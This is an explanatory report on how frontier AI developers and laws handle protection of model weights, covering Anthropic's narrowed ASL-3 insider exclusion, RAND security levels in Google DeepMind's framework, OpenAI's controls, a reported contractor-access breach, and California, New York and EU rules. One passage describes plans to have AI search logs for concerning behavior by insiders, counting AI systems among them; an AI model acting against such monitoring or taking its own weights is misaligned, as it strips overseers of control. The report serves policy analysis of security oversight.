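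On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for ASL-3. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the revision excluded all "sophisticated insiders" and all insiders whom a state had compromised. An insider counted as sophisticated if they had lasting access to systems that process the weights, or could request temporary access. The exclusion therefore covered many of the people best placed to steal the weights. Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 protections (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

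Anthropic may still have had some protection against these people, but it excluded them from the standard and so did not promise that this protection would be good enough. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* argues that "insider" referred to people who work at Anthropic, and not to employees of the cloud companies whose machines process the weights.

The July 2026 policy has no fixed list of security requirements for each level. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, so the narrower standard probably still describes the minimum. For models that could automate most AI research, Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for "concerning behavior by insiders", where insiders include both people and AI systems. The company describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets rather than hard commitments.

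Anthropic recommends more for the industry as a whole. At the same stage of AI development, it thinks developers will probably need security roughly equal to RAND's SL4. It also recommends controls strong enough to stop even a malicious chief executive from using a model to cause a catastrophe. This second recommendation is mainly about misuse inside the company, which protecting the weights from theft would not prevent. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own, because competitors might not follow them.

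The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also uses RAND's levels. The company recommends roughly SL2 for models that could help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out major cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Since SL2 doesn't cover insider theft, a developer could follow the recommendation for a model that could help people build such weapons and still be unable to stop its own staff from stealing it. Google may well protect its models better than this minimum.

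In 2025, when OpenAI began treating some models as highly capable in biology, it said it protected their weights with access controls, restrictions on outgoing data and monitoring, and that it ran an insider-risk programme. This description is too general to show how many employees could copy a model or which of them the controls would stop.

A newsletter article, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, estimates that leading AI companies are at roughly RAND's SL3. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but the incident shows why companies have to count contractors as insiders.

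### Legal duties to protect weights

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law lets each company choose its protections and does not limit how many people have access to the weights.

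Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovered a theft before anyone had used the model to cause harm might therefore have no duty to report it under this law. In a June 2026 proposal for wider regulation, Anthropic (2026) defines any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not it results in death or injury.

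New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach, including the published framework, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for them. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Signatories must set a security goal that covers insider threats. The code suggests measures such as background checks for people with access to unreleased weights and tighter control of the interfaces used to access those weights, but developers can choose other measures that work equally well. Signatories must also send regulators a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights.
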